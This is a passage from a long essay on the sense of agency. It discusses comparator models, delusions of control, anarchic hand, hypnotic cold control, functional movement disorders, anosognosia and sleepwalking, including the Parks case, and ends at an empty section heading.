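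Supporters of the comparator model have not always located the sense of agency in the match between predicted and actual feedback. According to *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025), Frith originally relied on a comparison that takes place before the movement has any effects. Blakemore and colleagues link the awareness of starting a movement to the prediction itself. They point out that Libet's participants reported moving slightly before they did, when there was no feedback to compare with the prediction. If so, someone could feel that she was starting to move even if no match followed.

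### An invented example

Suppose a woman uses a joystick to move a dot along a line on a screen, but sometimes a computer moves the dot instead. When she moves it, it ends up close to where her brain predicted, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. When the computer moves it, it is equally likely to end up anywhere within 10 cm of that point on either side, a range of 20 cm. Before the dot moves, each cause is equally likely. If the dot ends up d cm from the predicted point, the probability that she moved it is

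f(d) / (f(d) + 0.05), where f(d) = 0.399 × exp(−d²/2).

Here f(d) is the height of the bell curve at d, and 0.05 is the constant height of the computer's distribution, 1/20.

For an error of 0.5 cm, f(d) is about 0.352, so the probability that she moved the dot is 0.352/0.402, or about 88%. For an error of 3 cm, f(d) is about 0.0044, and the probability falls to about 8%. At an error of about 2 cm, she and the computer are equally likely to have moved the dot. Even a perfect match gives a probability of only 89%, because the computer might have put the dot there by chance.

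The brain could use a calculation like this to distinguish the effects it causes from other events. But the calculation doesn't imply that the woman feels anything when the probability is high.

### Errors that people correct without noticing

How much the brain weakens self-produced touch depends on timing. In a 1999 study that Blakemore and colleagues describe, people used their left hand to move a robotic arm, which made a second, foam-tipped arm stroke their right palm. Without telling them, the researchers delayed the stroke by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the more ticklish the stroke felt. The delayed strokes no longer matched the brain's prediction, so the brain presumably weakened them less. *The neural network of sensory attenuation*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, attributes the prediction to a network centred on the cerebellum.

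None of the participants noticed the delays, even though the mismatch was large enough to change what they felt in their palms. Nothing suggests that they stopped feeling they were moving the arm.

Fourneret and Jeannerod's line-drawing study gave a similar result. Participants could not see their hands, and when the computer bent the line, they had to move their hands well off the straight path to keep it straight on the screen. They succeeded, but their reports showed they didn't know their hands had gone off to the side. In another experiment, people pointed at a target that sometimes jumped while their eyes were moving. They didn't notice the jump, but their hands changed course towards the new position.

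These experiments show that people can correct a movement without being aware of the error or the correction. They give less support to the idea that a mismatch removes the sense of agency, because the people drawing lines presumably felt all along that they were drawing them, although their hands were not where the screen suggested. Blakemore and colleagues reply that people become aware of a discrepancy only when it is large or when they fail to reach their goal, but they admit that nobody knows how large it has to be. Without an independent estimate of that threshold, the model is hard to test. If someone still feels in control despite a mismatch, the model's supporters can say that the mismatch was too small.

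Phantom limbs fit better with the idea that the feeling comes from the prediction. Some of James's amputees, for example, could wiggle the toes of their missing feet. On Blakemore and colleagues' account, the brain still sends commands to the missing limb, and the forward model still predicts a movement, which the person experiences. Because no movement follows, the forward model gradually adapts, and many patients lose the ability. Most can quickly regain it by moving their other hand in front of a mirror, so that the missing hand seems to move. A match between prediction and feedback can't explain why the phantom moves in the first place, since the missing limb provides no feedback to match.

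### Delusions of control

Some people with schizophrenia believe that an outside force is making their movements. Blakemore and colleagues quote one who said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." Usually, the hand does what the patient meant it to do.

They propose that the forward model has gone wrong. The patient knows what he intends and can tell that his hand has moved, but he isn't aware of the predicted movement, so he isn't aware of starting the movement. Because the sensations from his hand weren't predicted, his brain doesn't weaken them and classifies them as coming from outside.

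Several experiments support this. Patients with these delusions have trouble with rapid corrections that depend on predicting where the hand will be, but they correct errors normally when they can see the hand. They also struggle to tell a video image of their own hand from one of someone else's hand making the same movement. Their own touch feels as strong to them as touch from outside, whereas other patients, like healthy people, find their own touch weaker. This last result isn't specific to delusions of control, however, because some of the patients who showed it heard voices instead.

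Poor prediction could explain why patients mistake another person's hand for their own, but not why they are convinced that someone else is moving their hand. In the dot example, suppose the woman's errors had a standard deviation of 2 cm, and her brain allowed for this. The probability that she had moved the dot would fall from 88% to about 79% at 0.5 cm, and rise from 8% to about 56% at 3 cm. She would be slightly less sure of her own movements and much more likely to mistake the computer's movements for hers.

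When the match fails, the comparator model predicts only that a feeling will be missing. A patient who lacked the feeling of moving his hand might conclude that he was tired or had developed a tic. Blakemore and colleagues say that a deluded patient's "belief system" must also be faulty, so that he interprets the strange sensation irrationally. They may be right, but then the comparator explains only why the movement feels odd, and something else has to explain the delusion.

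Moore and Fletcher (2012) suggest in *Sense of agency in health and disease* that a patient whose own movements keep surprising him may look for the most likely cause and come to believe in outside control. He then interprets later movements in light of that belief. In the example, if the woman started out 90% sure that the computer controlled the dot, an error of 0.5 cm would leave her only about 44% confident that she had moved it, even if nothing was wrong with her predictions. Moore and Fletcher acknowledge that much of their proposal is speculative. It also doesn't explain why a patient would think of outside control at all, when most people would find almost any other explanation more likely.

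### Rival accounts

In 2008 Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen argued that the comparator model explains neither the feeling of agency nor the judgement of agency. On their two-level account, the brain produces the feeling by weighing indicators such as predictions, sensory feedback and the surrounding circumstances. The person then forms a judgement by interpreting the feeling in light of her beliefs. The account easily accommodates the delusion, since a patient could have an abnormal feeling and then separately misjudge what caused it.

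*Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* (2009) replies that some of their evidence, including one of their clinical cases, actually supports the comparator model. Zito, Wiest and Aybek (2020), in *Neural correlates of sense of agency in motor control*, accept the distinction between levels but think the comparator model explains the feeling of agency well enough. They describe this feeling as an unconscious process that tags movements as self-caused or not. If they are right, the feeling isn't an experience, and its presence in every action would not show that acting requires consciousness.

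In Moore and Fletcher's own account, the sense of agency results from combining cues according to their reliability. They borrow the idea from research on perception. When people judge an object's size by sight and touch, they rely mostly on sight, but they rely more on touch if experimenters blur what they see. In the standard formula, each cue's weight is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its errors. A cue whose errors have twice the standard deviation of another's therefore gets a quarter of the weight.

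In the dot example, an error of 3 cm gave odds of about 1 to 11 that the woman had moved the dot. Suppose she also felt her hand push the joystick at the right moment, and that this feeling was twenty times as likely if she had moved the dot as if she had not. If the two cues are independent given the cause, we can multiply the odds by twenty, which gives a probability of about 64% that she moved the dot. Good evidence from her hand could therefore outweigh a poor match on the screen.

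This account makes sense of Synofzik and colleagues' (2010) finding that schizophrenia patients' internal information about their movements was about twice as variable as other people's, and that what they saw influenced their judgements about twice as much. It also suggests why hearing a word beforehand affected temporal binding more when people's movements were involuntary. Moore and Fletcher concede that the evidence is indirect, because no one had separately varied the reliability of two cues to agency, as researchers had done with sight and touch.

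Christensen and Grünbaum argue that a motor signal could produce the feeling of moving one's own body without any comparison, and that this simpler account would explain the evidence equally well.

It isn't clear that one mechanism could explain both this feeling and the sense of controlling outside events. Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, had 40 people play a virtual ball-throwing game and altered what they saw of either the throw or the ball's flight. They chose which of two throws they had controlled more, then rated their confidence. On average, they judged their own accuracy about equally well in both conditions, but people who did this well in one condition weren't especially likely to do it well in the other. The researchers cautiously suggest that separate processes are involved, but this finding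 comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

The 2025 paper on integral forward models extends the comparator model using predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and tries to reduce the errors. In the usual model, the forward model is a separate component that receives a copy of a command. In predictive processing, one representation is both the prediction and the command. For example, the prediction that the hand will be at the cup is also the command that moves it there. The sense of agency then comes from reducing errors over time, as when someone keeps adjusting her footing on rocky ground, rather than from a match between prediction and input at one moment.

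The paper claims that this version can deal with an objection from Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen. Some patients believe that other people put thoughts into their minds, but often only for short periods and about particular subjects. If a single comparator had broken down, all of their thoughts should seem foreign. But if prediction occurs throughout the brain, errors could persist in some places and not others. This is possible, but the argument is mostly conceptual, and we can't use it to predict which thoughts should seem foreign.

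On this view, a driver on a snowy road has a stronger sense of agency than one on a clear motorway, because she has more errors to reduce. The feeling should therefore be weakest in easy, familiar actions such as turning a page, which produce hardly any error. So this version of the theory gives little support to the claim that every action comes with a sense of agency.

### Prediction and inference after the event

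Comparator models emphasise prediction, while theories such as Wegner's emphasise inference after the action. An experiment by Moore and Haggard (2008) suggests that both contribute to temporal binding. When a tone was likely to follow a key press, people judged the press to have come later, closer to the expected tone, even on trials where no tone came. When the tone was less likely, they did this only if it came. In that case the tone must have changed their judgement of the press retrospectively, because it came too late to affect a prediction.

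*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers 75 published studies of temporal binding. It found a modest shift in the judged time of the action and a large shift in the judged time of the outcome. Both shifts were larger for more voluntary actions. The outcome shift also depended on whether people saw, heard or felt the outcome, how pleasant it was and how long it took to arrive.

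A separate analysis of 48 brain-imaging studies linked voluntary action to a network that includes the cerebellum and areas involved in preparing movements. This network may contribute to both shifts. The researchers linked other areas, which respond to pleasantness or delay, only to the shift in the outcome. They concluded that binding reflects both motor processes and processes that aren't specific to movement.

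That is evidence against explaining binding by motor prediction alone, but it's weaker evidence about the feeling of agency. None of the imaging studies in that analysis measured binding, so the researchers had to connect the two sets of results through factors that appeared in both, such as delay. And if binding mostly reflects predictability, as *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* concludes, we may learn little about what people feel even from a very large number of binding studies.

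Zito and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 imaging studies avoids this problem because it covers tasks in which researchers distorted what people saw of their movements. Areas where the temporal and parietal lobes meet were more active when people had less control, but no area was reliably more active when they had normal control. Perhaps the brain signals only that something has gone wrong and has no separate signal for ordinary acting. But only 11 experiments looked for activity linked to normal control, compared with 20 for reduced control, so the meta-analysis may have missed such a signal.

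### Whether the feeling makes the movement an action

On the usual comparator model, the brain has to issue a command before it can predict the result, and the hand has to start moving before there is any feedback to compare with that prediction. Whatever made the woman's reach for the cup an action, such as an intention that caused it, therefore seems to have been present before the comparison produced her sense of agency. She can then learn from that feeling that she acted, but it doesn't make her reach an action.

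Someone who thinks the feeling is necessary can reply that actions take time, and that the woman may feel herself reaching well before she has the cup. They can add that the model is a theory of the feeling and does not imply that a command to the muscles is enough for an action. The point about timing is fair, but her reach was already under her control before the comparison with feedback, because her brain had set the command to suit her goal and could correct it early. It is hard to see why the reach should become an action only after that comparison.

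The brain uses predictions to guide movements, and a movement the agent can't guide may not be an action. This suggests that acting requires prediction, but not that it requires a feeling of agency. The people who drew straight lines on a distorted screen guided their hands very well without being aware of how they were doing it.

The best reply to the objection that the feeling of agency comes too late is probably to deny that the feeling is a report on the action. The philosopher Tim Bayne distinguishes experiences that are about one's agency, as seeing a cup is about the cup, from the experiential character of actions or tryings themselves. If a single representation is both command and prediction, the feeling could belong to the process that produces the movement, and the objection would fail. This view would suit Ginet, who thinks the felt quality belongs to the willing itself.

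A process that is sometimes felt might not always be felt. Predictive processing does not imply that every prediction that moves a limb is conscious, and its account of the motorway driver suggests that the feeling fades as driving becomes easier. Anyone who holds that acting requires a sense of agency would need a separate reason to think that the feeling never disappears completely.

The comparator model is compatible with the claim that only a being that sometimes feels itself acting can act. People need working forward models to control their bodies well, and they may have to learn to use them. But the comparator model explains this control through commands, predictions and errors, which engineers can also build into a machine. It therefore gives no reason to think that a being must ever feel itself acting to have this control.

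## Actions that do not feel like one's own, and the feeling of acting without action

Some people find a hand reaching for a cup, rising into the air or shaking, and insist that they are not doing it. Others have a paralysed arm and insist that they have just raised it. Such cases suggest an argument for separating acting from the feeling of acting:

1. Some people act without a sense of agency.
2. So an act does not require a sense of agency.
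3. Some people have a sense of agency when they have not acted.
4. So a sense of agency does not guarantee that the person has acted.

If some actions occur without a sense of agency, and people sometimes have that sense when they have not acted, then it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a given act. Only the first point counts against the claim that every action requires a sense of agency, since that claim allows the feeling to be false sometimes.

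A patient's report that "I didn't do that" doesn't establish the first premise. Her movement may be like a knee-jerk, so we need to know whether it was aimed at something and would have adjusted to an obstacle. Even if both are true, the movement may have served only some system in her brain and no intention of hers. Her denial is also a judgement of agency, which she could sincerely make even if she had some faint experience of acting.

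### The anarchic hand

*Agentive awareness is not sensory awareness* (Mylopoulos, 2014) quotes the neurologist Sergio Della Sala's account of a dinner with a patient, Mrs GP, and her family. To her dismay, her left hand picked up some leftover fish-bones and put them in her mouth. A little later, while she was begging it not to embarrass her again, it grabbed the ice-cream her brother was licking. Her right hand intervened, and the ice-cream fell on the floor. She apologised and said the hand had a mind of its own.

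Della Sala and his colleagues call this condition anarchic hand. Patients accept that the hand is part of their body but say they can't control it. Most researchers use the older term "alien hand", which can also cover patients who feel that the hand isn't theirs. *Alien Hand* (Mark, 2025) describes three main forms. In the frontal form, which usually follows damage to the inner surface of the opposite frontal lobe, the hand grasps nearby objects and may not let go. The callosal form follows damage in or near the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and involves more complex behaviour. One patient was shaving with one hand when the other unzipped his jacket. In the posterior form, patients have poor sensation in the arm, which may float upwards or pinch the other arm.

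The movements are often skilful. According to Pacherie, the hand is unusually susceptible to nearby objects, but once it starts a movement towards one, it completes it successfully. The movements often conflict with what the patient wants. One patient's hand lifted a cup of tea to his lips although he knew that the tea was too hot to drink. Another patient gripped an examiner's fingers and couldn't let go, however hard he tried, but let go immediately when the examiner told him to. There isn't always a conflict, however, and a third patient complained that his hand made movements before he had intended them.

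It is harder to say what these patients experience. The philosopher Tim Bayne has suggested that they deny having acted because an experience of something happening has replaced the usual experience of doing it. Mylopoulos replies that we can explain the denial without assuming such a replacement. Mrs GP knows that she can't stop the hand and that it is doing things she doesn't want, which gives her enough reason to say that she isn't doing them.

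Pacherie compares these patients with people who have utilization behaviour, another disorder that follows frontal damage. When an examiner put three pairs of glasses in front of one such patient, one after another, he put on each pair and ended up wearing all three. People with utilization behaviour aren't surprised by what they do, and explain it with remarks like "I thought you wanted me to use them". In both disorders, objects set off the behaviour, and the brain's comparisons between predicted and actual feedback appear to be intact. If those comparisons were enough for a sense of agency, both groups should have one.

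Pacherie considers whether patients with an anarchic hand have a thin sense of agency, which they reject because the movement makes no sense to them, but she thinks this can't be the whole explanation. She suggests that willed actions have a feeling of their own, perhaps of urge or effort. Patients with an anarchic hand can still form intentions but can't make the hand carry them out, so they experience their will as powerless. Patients with utilization behaviour have lost the capacity to will their actions, so they can't experience any of them as unwilled. On this view, Mrs GP lacks the feeling that goes with willing, but we can't tell whether she lacks every experience of acting.

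### Whether the hand's movements are the patient's actions

Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, gives a more serious reason to doubt that the anarchic hand is a counterexample. He accepts that its movements have goals but denies that they involve the patient's will, because objects in view trigger them whatever the patient believes or intends. He compares them to movements that a surgeon produces by stimulating the motor cortex. Rigato (2019) also excludes them from action proper, calling them "sub-actional" and discussing them under the heading of zombie-like behaviour.

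Bayne contrasts the anarchic hand with ordinary weakness of will. A man who has given up sugar may reach for a doughnut at an office party, but he will keep his hands in his pockets if someone tells him that it is poisonous or offers him a million dollars to resist. As far as Bayne knows, neither the warning nor the offer would affect an anarchic hand, and the patient would have to restrain it, perhaps by sitting on it. Absent-minded actions, like weak-willed ones, respond to reasons to stop. Someone pacing a room while lost in thought would stop on noticing a venomous snake in the corner.

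This seems a good test of whether a movement belongs to the person, although apparently nobody has tried it with an actual bribe. The patient who let go when the examiner told him to shows that an anarchic hand can respond to more than the objects around it. But the hand responded to the examiner's wishes rather than the patient's, which hardly makes the grip the patient's action.

Bayne mentions Christopher Peacocke's suggestion that these are "actions without an agent". If an action is something an agent does, no action can lack an agent. Even if such actions are possible, they don't show that a person can act without a sense of agency, because no person performs them.

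The callosal form may be different. Mark describes a common hypothesis that damage to the corpus callosum divides consciousness, leaving two units that can each perceive, plan and direct movement. Usually only one of them, more often the left half of the brain, can say much. If so, the hand that unzipped the jacket might have carried out an intention of the silent half. Somebody or something may well have acted, but the patient's spoken denial would be evidence only of what the speaking half experienced, and the silent half might have felt itself unzipping the jacket.

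### Hypnosis and cold control

A hypnotist tells a man that his arm is getting lighter, and it rises. The man says it went up by itself. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (Lush and Dienes, 2019) describes the cold control theory, which holds that he raised it intentionally and only experienced it as involuntary. In *Executive control without conscious awareness*, Dienes and Perner base the theory on the philosopher David Rosenthal's account of consciousness.

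Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a thought about being in it, which he calls a higher-order thought, or HOT. An intention to raise an arm is a sort of inner instruction, and it becomes conscious when the person also has the thought that they are intending to raise the arm. Dienes and Perner propose that a hypnotised person forms the intention without the HOT, which is why they call the control "cold".

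The theory also covers hallucinations. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* describes someone responding to a suggestion that a mosquito is buzzing nearby. On this account, he intentionally imagines the sound but isn't aware of intending to, so he seems to hear a mosquito.

Dienes and Perner need evidence that the intention exists, because the person denies having it. They start from a model by Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, in which habits compete to control behaviour and the strongest wins unless a supervisory system intervenes. People need this system to do something new or to resist a strong habit. If someone accepts the suggestion that the number four doesn't exist for her, she may count her fingers as "one, two, three, five, six". Saying "four" after "three" is a very strong habit, so something must be suppressing it.

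Laboratory studies support this. People are normally slow to name a word's ink colour if the word names another colour. Amir Raz and colleagues told highly hypnotisable people that they couldn't read the words, which greatly reduced or removed the delay. In another study, a highly hypnotisable person given a suggestion of blindness reported the emotions on photographed faces less accurately than chance. To do worse than guessing, the person must have taken in some of the right answers and avoided them.

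Hypnotic responses are aimed at a goal and overcome obstacles, and they seem to serve the person's own intention. Someone who has agreed to take part in a hypnosis experiment has a reason to do what the hypnotist suggests. Dienes and Perner hold that people form these intentions only when doing so suits their situation and other plans. An anarchic hand, by contrast, will grab an ice cream regardless of what the person has planned.

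Erik Woody and Kenneth Bowers proposed a rival to cold control theory, in which hypnotic suggestions produce behaviour without any intention (Dienes and Semmens-Wheeler, 2012). The two theories make different predictions about people whose frontal lobes work poorly. If such a person often fails to do something intentionally, cold control theory predicts that she will fail just as often under hypnosis, but on Woody and Bowers's theory she might succeed.

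Cold control theory also implies that an unconscious intention should achieve no more than a conscious one, because the two differ only in whether the person is aware of them. In *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, Palfi, Parris and colleagues (2021) report a pilot result that calls the theory's core idea into question. In *Phenomenological control as cold control*, Dienes, Lush and colleagues (2022) reviewed work from their own laboratory and found no evidence that cold control gives people extra abilities. The theory is therefore plausible but not established. If Woody and Bowers are right, the man whose arm rose may be no better a counterexample than Mrs GP.

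Lush and Dienes report a consensus that people who respond to hypnosis are describing genuine changes in their experience and not just playing along. But if Block is right that people can have experiences they don't have access to, a hypnotised man might feel that he is raising his arm without knowing that he feels this. This is much harder to make sense of on Rosenthal's theory, because a feeling would not be conscious if the man had no thought of having it. The case that acting doesn't require a sense of agency therefore depends partly on which theory of consciousness is correct.

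Dienes and Perner think that hypnotised people differ in how much awareness of their intentions they lose. A less hypnotisable person may still think that he is intending to lower his arm, but not be aware of having that thought. He would then consciously intend the movement but wrongly describe it as involuntary. Highly hypnotisable people may not even have the thought that they are intending to move. In one experiment, people heard a suggestion that an arm was rigid while they imagined bending it. The highly hypnotisable people responded as well as usual, but the others did much worse, apparently because they had to keep the suggested action in mind. The best candidates for action without a sense of agency are therefore the highly hypnotisable, who are a minority of hypnotic subjects.

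Bayne could try to resist this case as well. He argues that a volition has to be the person's own, and so must be able to contribute directly to the central coordination of what the person thinks and does. He holds that only conscious representations can do that, so he concludes that volitions must be conscious. He defends the claim about conscious representations mainly by analogy with perception, where unconscious information may speed up or slow down our thinking but doesn't seem to be available as a reason. If cold control theory is right, the analogy fails, because suppressing the number four to follow an instruction looks very much like central coordination. Bayne could answer that some awareness of acting remains in the background, but then he has to say that people who report no such awareness are mistaken.

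### Tremors and Ouija boards

Functional movement disorders may be another example. Patients have tremors, jerks or abnormal postures that other neurological conditions don't explain. *We Move or Are We Moved?* lists signs of voluntary control. The movement may fade when the patient is distracted, may start or stop at an examiner's suggestion, and can't keep its own pattern while the other side of the body makes a competing movement. In some patients, a readiness potential precedes the movement. Yet patients say clearly that the movements are involuntary. *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming* raises the possibility that the brain produces them as it does voluntary movements, and that only the conscious experience is abnormal.

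Patients with functional movement disorders don't seem to be pretending. *Neuroimaging in Functional Movement Disorders* describes a study by Valerie Voon and colleagues, who scanned patients during their functional tremor and again while they deliberately imitated it. An area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet, which researchers associate with the sense of agency, was less active during the functional tremor than during the imitation. Nahab, Kundu and colleagues (2017), in *Impaired sense of agency in functional movement disorders*, also treat the feeling that the movements are involuntary as a problem with the sense of agency. *The Moving Rubber Hand Illusion* found that patients' explicit sense of agency for tapping movements was preserved, so the problem needn't affect everything a patient does.

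*Virtual reality in functional neurological disorder* reports that these patients also show less temporal binding and less weakening of self-produced sensations. This is weak evidence that a feeling is missing, for the same reasons that both measures are doubtful in healthy people.

Functional disorders are a better example than the anarchic hand in one respect, because the movements depend on the patient's own attention and expectations. But it is hard to say what a tremor is aimed at or what intention it serves. The readiness potential doesn't help much if it reflects only fluctuations that happen to end in a movement. *Functional Neurological Disorder*, a 2026 review, stresses that impaired agency in these patients is not the same as voluntary control. A tremor might still resemble O'Shaughnessy's idle tongue movements, but patients generally can't stop it as soon as they notice it. Tremors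 therefore give someone who believes that action requires a sense of agency little reason to change her mind.

Healthy people can produce something similar with a Ouija board, by resting their fingers on a pointer that slides between letters. *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory* explains that the players make tiny movements, which the pointer amplifies, and that they often credit a spirit because they have no sense of agency over the result. This is the standard example of ideomotor action, in which merely thinking of a movement or its result causes the movement.

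If the pointer spells out a sensible answer, somebody's movements are presumably aimed at the right letters. A player who feels her hand following the pointer may be wrong only about who is steering, like the participants in the I Spy experiment. *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory* also compares the process to a reflex, triggered by the anticipation of a result. If it is a reflex, the players do not intentionally spell out the message, though they do intentionally keep their fingers on the pointer.

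### Feeling that one has moved

Some people whose left side is paralysed after damage to the right half of the brain deny that anything is wrong, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports anosognosia in 10 to 18 per cent of patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke. When asked to raise the paralysed arm, some of these patients say they have done so. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* notes that they may deny the problem even after an examiner demonstrates it by asking them to clap.

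*Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* gives a two-part explanation for why patients can feel that they have moved a paralysed arm. Damage to the brain areas that monitor movement prevents the patient from noticing that the arm has not moved. The areas that plan movement still work, so the brain programs the movement and predicts its results, and the prediction produces a false experience of having moved. Experiments in which patients use both hands support this explanation, because they suggest that the brain programs movements of the paralysed hand much as it does those of the healthy one.

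If this is right, patients can have a sense of agency for a movement that never occurred. But they may still have acted. A patient whose brain has programmed the movement in response to a request has probably tried to raise her arm, as Landry's patient did, and on Hornsby's view trying is acting. She would then be right that she acted and wrong only that her arm moved. The patients who felt they had moved when a surgeon stimulated the parietal lobe are better evidence for the third premise, since it is less clear that they tried to do anything.

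Some patients with anosognosia may only believe that they have moved. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes several dimensions of their awareness, some of which aren't about movement. A patient who thinks she is healthy might assume that her arm went up when she was asked to raise it.

In an example from Dienes and Perner, a hypnotist tells a woman that her arm is as stiff as an iron bar and challenges her to bend it. They suggest that she might tense opposing muscles without realising that she intends to fail. But she could also form no intention to bend the arm and merely have the false thought that she is trying. They call this second possibility "empty heat", because she has the higher-order thought without an intention to bend the arm. If this happens, Ruben is wrong to say that anyone who believes he has tried to do something has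 tried to do it. In one study, about 70 per cent of people who passed such a challenge said that they had tried to bend the arm, but their reports don't show how many of them really had.

### Patients who are conscious throughout

Mrs GP was awake and embarrassed when her hand took the ice-cream, and a hypnotised man can usually report that his arm is going up. Even if he raises it without any sense of agency, he still has many other experiences. If cold control theory is right, his case is a counterexample to the claim that every act requires a sense of agency, but it doesn't show that a being with no experience could act.

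These cases do not refute the weaker requirement on the agent either. Moore and Fletcher point out that patients with an anarchic hand still experience their other movements as voluntary.

The closest thing to an exception is in Mark's review, which mentions reports of alien hands that groped, slapped or choked patients in their sleep, often waking them. But if such movements aren't the patient's actions when she is awake, they probably aren't when she is asleep either.

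## Sleepwalking, seizures and unresponsive patients

Unlike Mrs GP and the hypnotised volunteers, sleepwalkers and people having certain epileptic seizures may have no experiences, yet they walk, talk and handle objects. Such complex behaviour is called an automatism when the person's awareness is absent or greatly reduced. If an automatism can be an intentional action, a person can act without experiencing anything at the time.

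### Partial awakening

Sleepwalking happens when someone wakes only partly from non-REM sleep, usually from its deepest stage and early in the night. Castelnovo, Siclari and colleagues, in *Conscious experiences during non-rapid eye movement sleep parasomnias*, describe people in this state who leave the house, drive or have sex. Some prepare and eat food, or occasionally things that aren't edible. Their eyes are open and they can move about without stumbling, but they respond poorly to other people and sometimes to pain.

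Parts of the sleepwalker's brain seem to be awake while others are asleep. *Adult NREM Parasomnias*, a 2018 review, describes a recording from electrodes inside a patient's brain during an episode. The motor and cingulate cortices showed the fast activity typical of waking, while association areas in the frontal and parietal lobes showed more of the slow waves of deep sleep. *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes* (Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues, 2026) also describes sleepwalking and related disorders as waking and sleep occurring together. So we can't tell whether someone is conscious just from knowing that she is sleepwalking.

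### Kenneth Parks

In the early hours of 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said that he had just killed two people. He had been on very good terms with both in-laws. They had supported him after he lost money on horse races, stole from his employer and lost his job, and he was due to have supper with them that day to discuss his problems.

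Five doctors testified that Parks had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution called nobody to contradict them. The jury acquitted him of murder, and the judge acquitted him of attempted murder. The prosecution appealed, arguing that sleepwalking was a "disease of the mind", which would have meant a verdict of insanity rather than an outright acquittal. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the acquittal in *R. v. Parks* (1992). The judges disagreed only about whether the trial judge should consider an order to prevent a repetition.

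The doctors said that a sleepwalker can't intend anything, understand what he is doing or stop himself. One explained that the cortex is effectively in a coma during deep sleep, and that older and deeper parts of the brain produce more or less reflexive movements. This is hard to reconcile with the later recording in which the motor cortex looked awake. It also isn't clear that Parks experienced nothing. In their review, Castelnovo and colleagues list a 1994 case report by Roger Broughton, one of the doctors who testified, about a 23-year-old man who had driven while sleepwalking. The man is evidently Parks, and they report that he had amnesia with patchy recall of isolated events.

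### Unconscious movement in the criminal law

The Canadian judges treated automatism as the absence of a voluntary act, and the prosecution has to prove a voluntary act for any crime. They quoted the English judge Lord Denning, who counted as involuntary both an act "done by the muscles without any control by the mind", such as a spasm, and an act by someone who isn't conscious of what he is doing, such as a sleepwalker. But steering a car for 23 kilometres takes control that a spasm lacks. *The Ontario Court of Appeal Takes a New Look at Automatism* quotes an earlier Canadian definition, which describes a person who, "though capable of action, is not conscious of what he is doing". Under that wording, a sleepwalker could still be acting.

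The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, which has influenced the criminal law of many US states, excludes "a bodily movement during unconsciousness or sleep" from voluntary acts, along with reflexes, convulsions and conduct during hypnosis. It defines an act as any bodily movement, voluntary or not, so even a convulsion is an act. It also recognises movements that result from a person's "effort or determination", whether "conscious or habitual", which suggests that a voluntary act need not be consciously willed. Australia's federal code, set out in the Attorney-General's Department's *4.2 Voluntariness*, requires conduct to be a product of the person's will, as Moore's volitional theory would. It also does not count acts performed during sleep as voluntary.

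These rules exist to decide whom the state may punish, so they aren't evidence about what an action is. One reason for them is that the threat of punishment can't deter people from movements they don't control.

Public safety also affects the verdict. In an English case, a man called Burgess struck a sleeping friend on the head with a video recorder. He said he had been asleep too, and a defence expert agreed that he had been sleepwalking, but the court found him insane instead of acquitting him outright. In *R. v. Luedecke* (2008), the Ontario Court of Appeal set aside the acquittal of a man who had committed a sexual assault while asleep. The court accepted that his conduct was involuntary, but his condition was hereditary and likely to recur, so it ordered a new trial to decide only whether mental disorder was the reason he wasn't responsible. By then, Canadian judges had to start by assuming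 that an automatism comes from a disease of the mind. None of this depended on a new view about whether sleepwalkers act.

### Asking people straight after an episode

Sleep researchers long regarded sleepwalking as mostly unconscious, partly because they thought deep sleep was almost dreamless. To test this, Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, studied 22 adults with sleepwalking or similar disorders. They recorded the patients' brain activity with 256 scalp electrodes during one ordinary night, and again during daytime sleep after 25 hours awake. In the daytime session, they played increasingly loud sounds while the patients were in deep sleep to provoke episodes. When an episode ended, an experimenter called the patient's name over an intercom and asked what the patient had just been experiencing.

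Three experts had to agree that an episode was genuine, and interviews followed 57 of those that qualified.

| Report after the episode | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An experience the patient could describe | 32 | 56% |
| An experience whose content the patient could not recall | 14 | 25% |
| No experience | 11 | 19% |

Some patients described urgent tasks, such as saving ladybirds from dying or finding a baby daughter who had fallen out of bed. Others reported a single image or a thought about taxes.

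In a quarter of the reports, patients said they had experienced something but could not recall what, as people sometimes do after waking from a dream. Cataldi and colleagues found that these reports, like the detailed ones, tended to follow a drop in slow-wave activity at the back of the brain, although the evidence was weaker because there were so few episodes. An area of the right temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus, which is important for memory, was more active before patients moved when they could later recall the content than when they could not. This suggests that some patients had experiences that their brains failed to store.

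The patients who reported no experience might have had one and forgotten it. The scalp recordings are some evidence against this, because they showed more slow waves at the back of the brain before those episodes. But researchers identified this pattern as a sign of unconsciousness by waking sleepers and asking what they had experienced, so this evidence also depends on reports. There were also only 11 of these episodes, from seven patients.

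In their review, Castelnovo and colleagues estimate that adults recall an experience after about 50 to 60 per cent of episodes if asked immediately afterwards. In an older study of 12 people with sleep terrors, the figure was 58 per cent. Children seem to recall much less. In the only systematic study, four of 20 children could describe an experience from any past episode. Children may have fewer experiences, or they may be less likely to wake soon enough to remember them.

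### Penfield's patients

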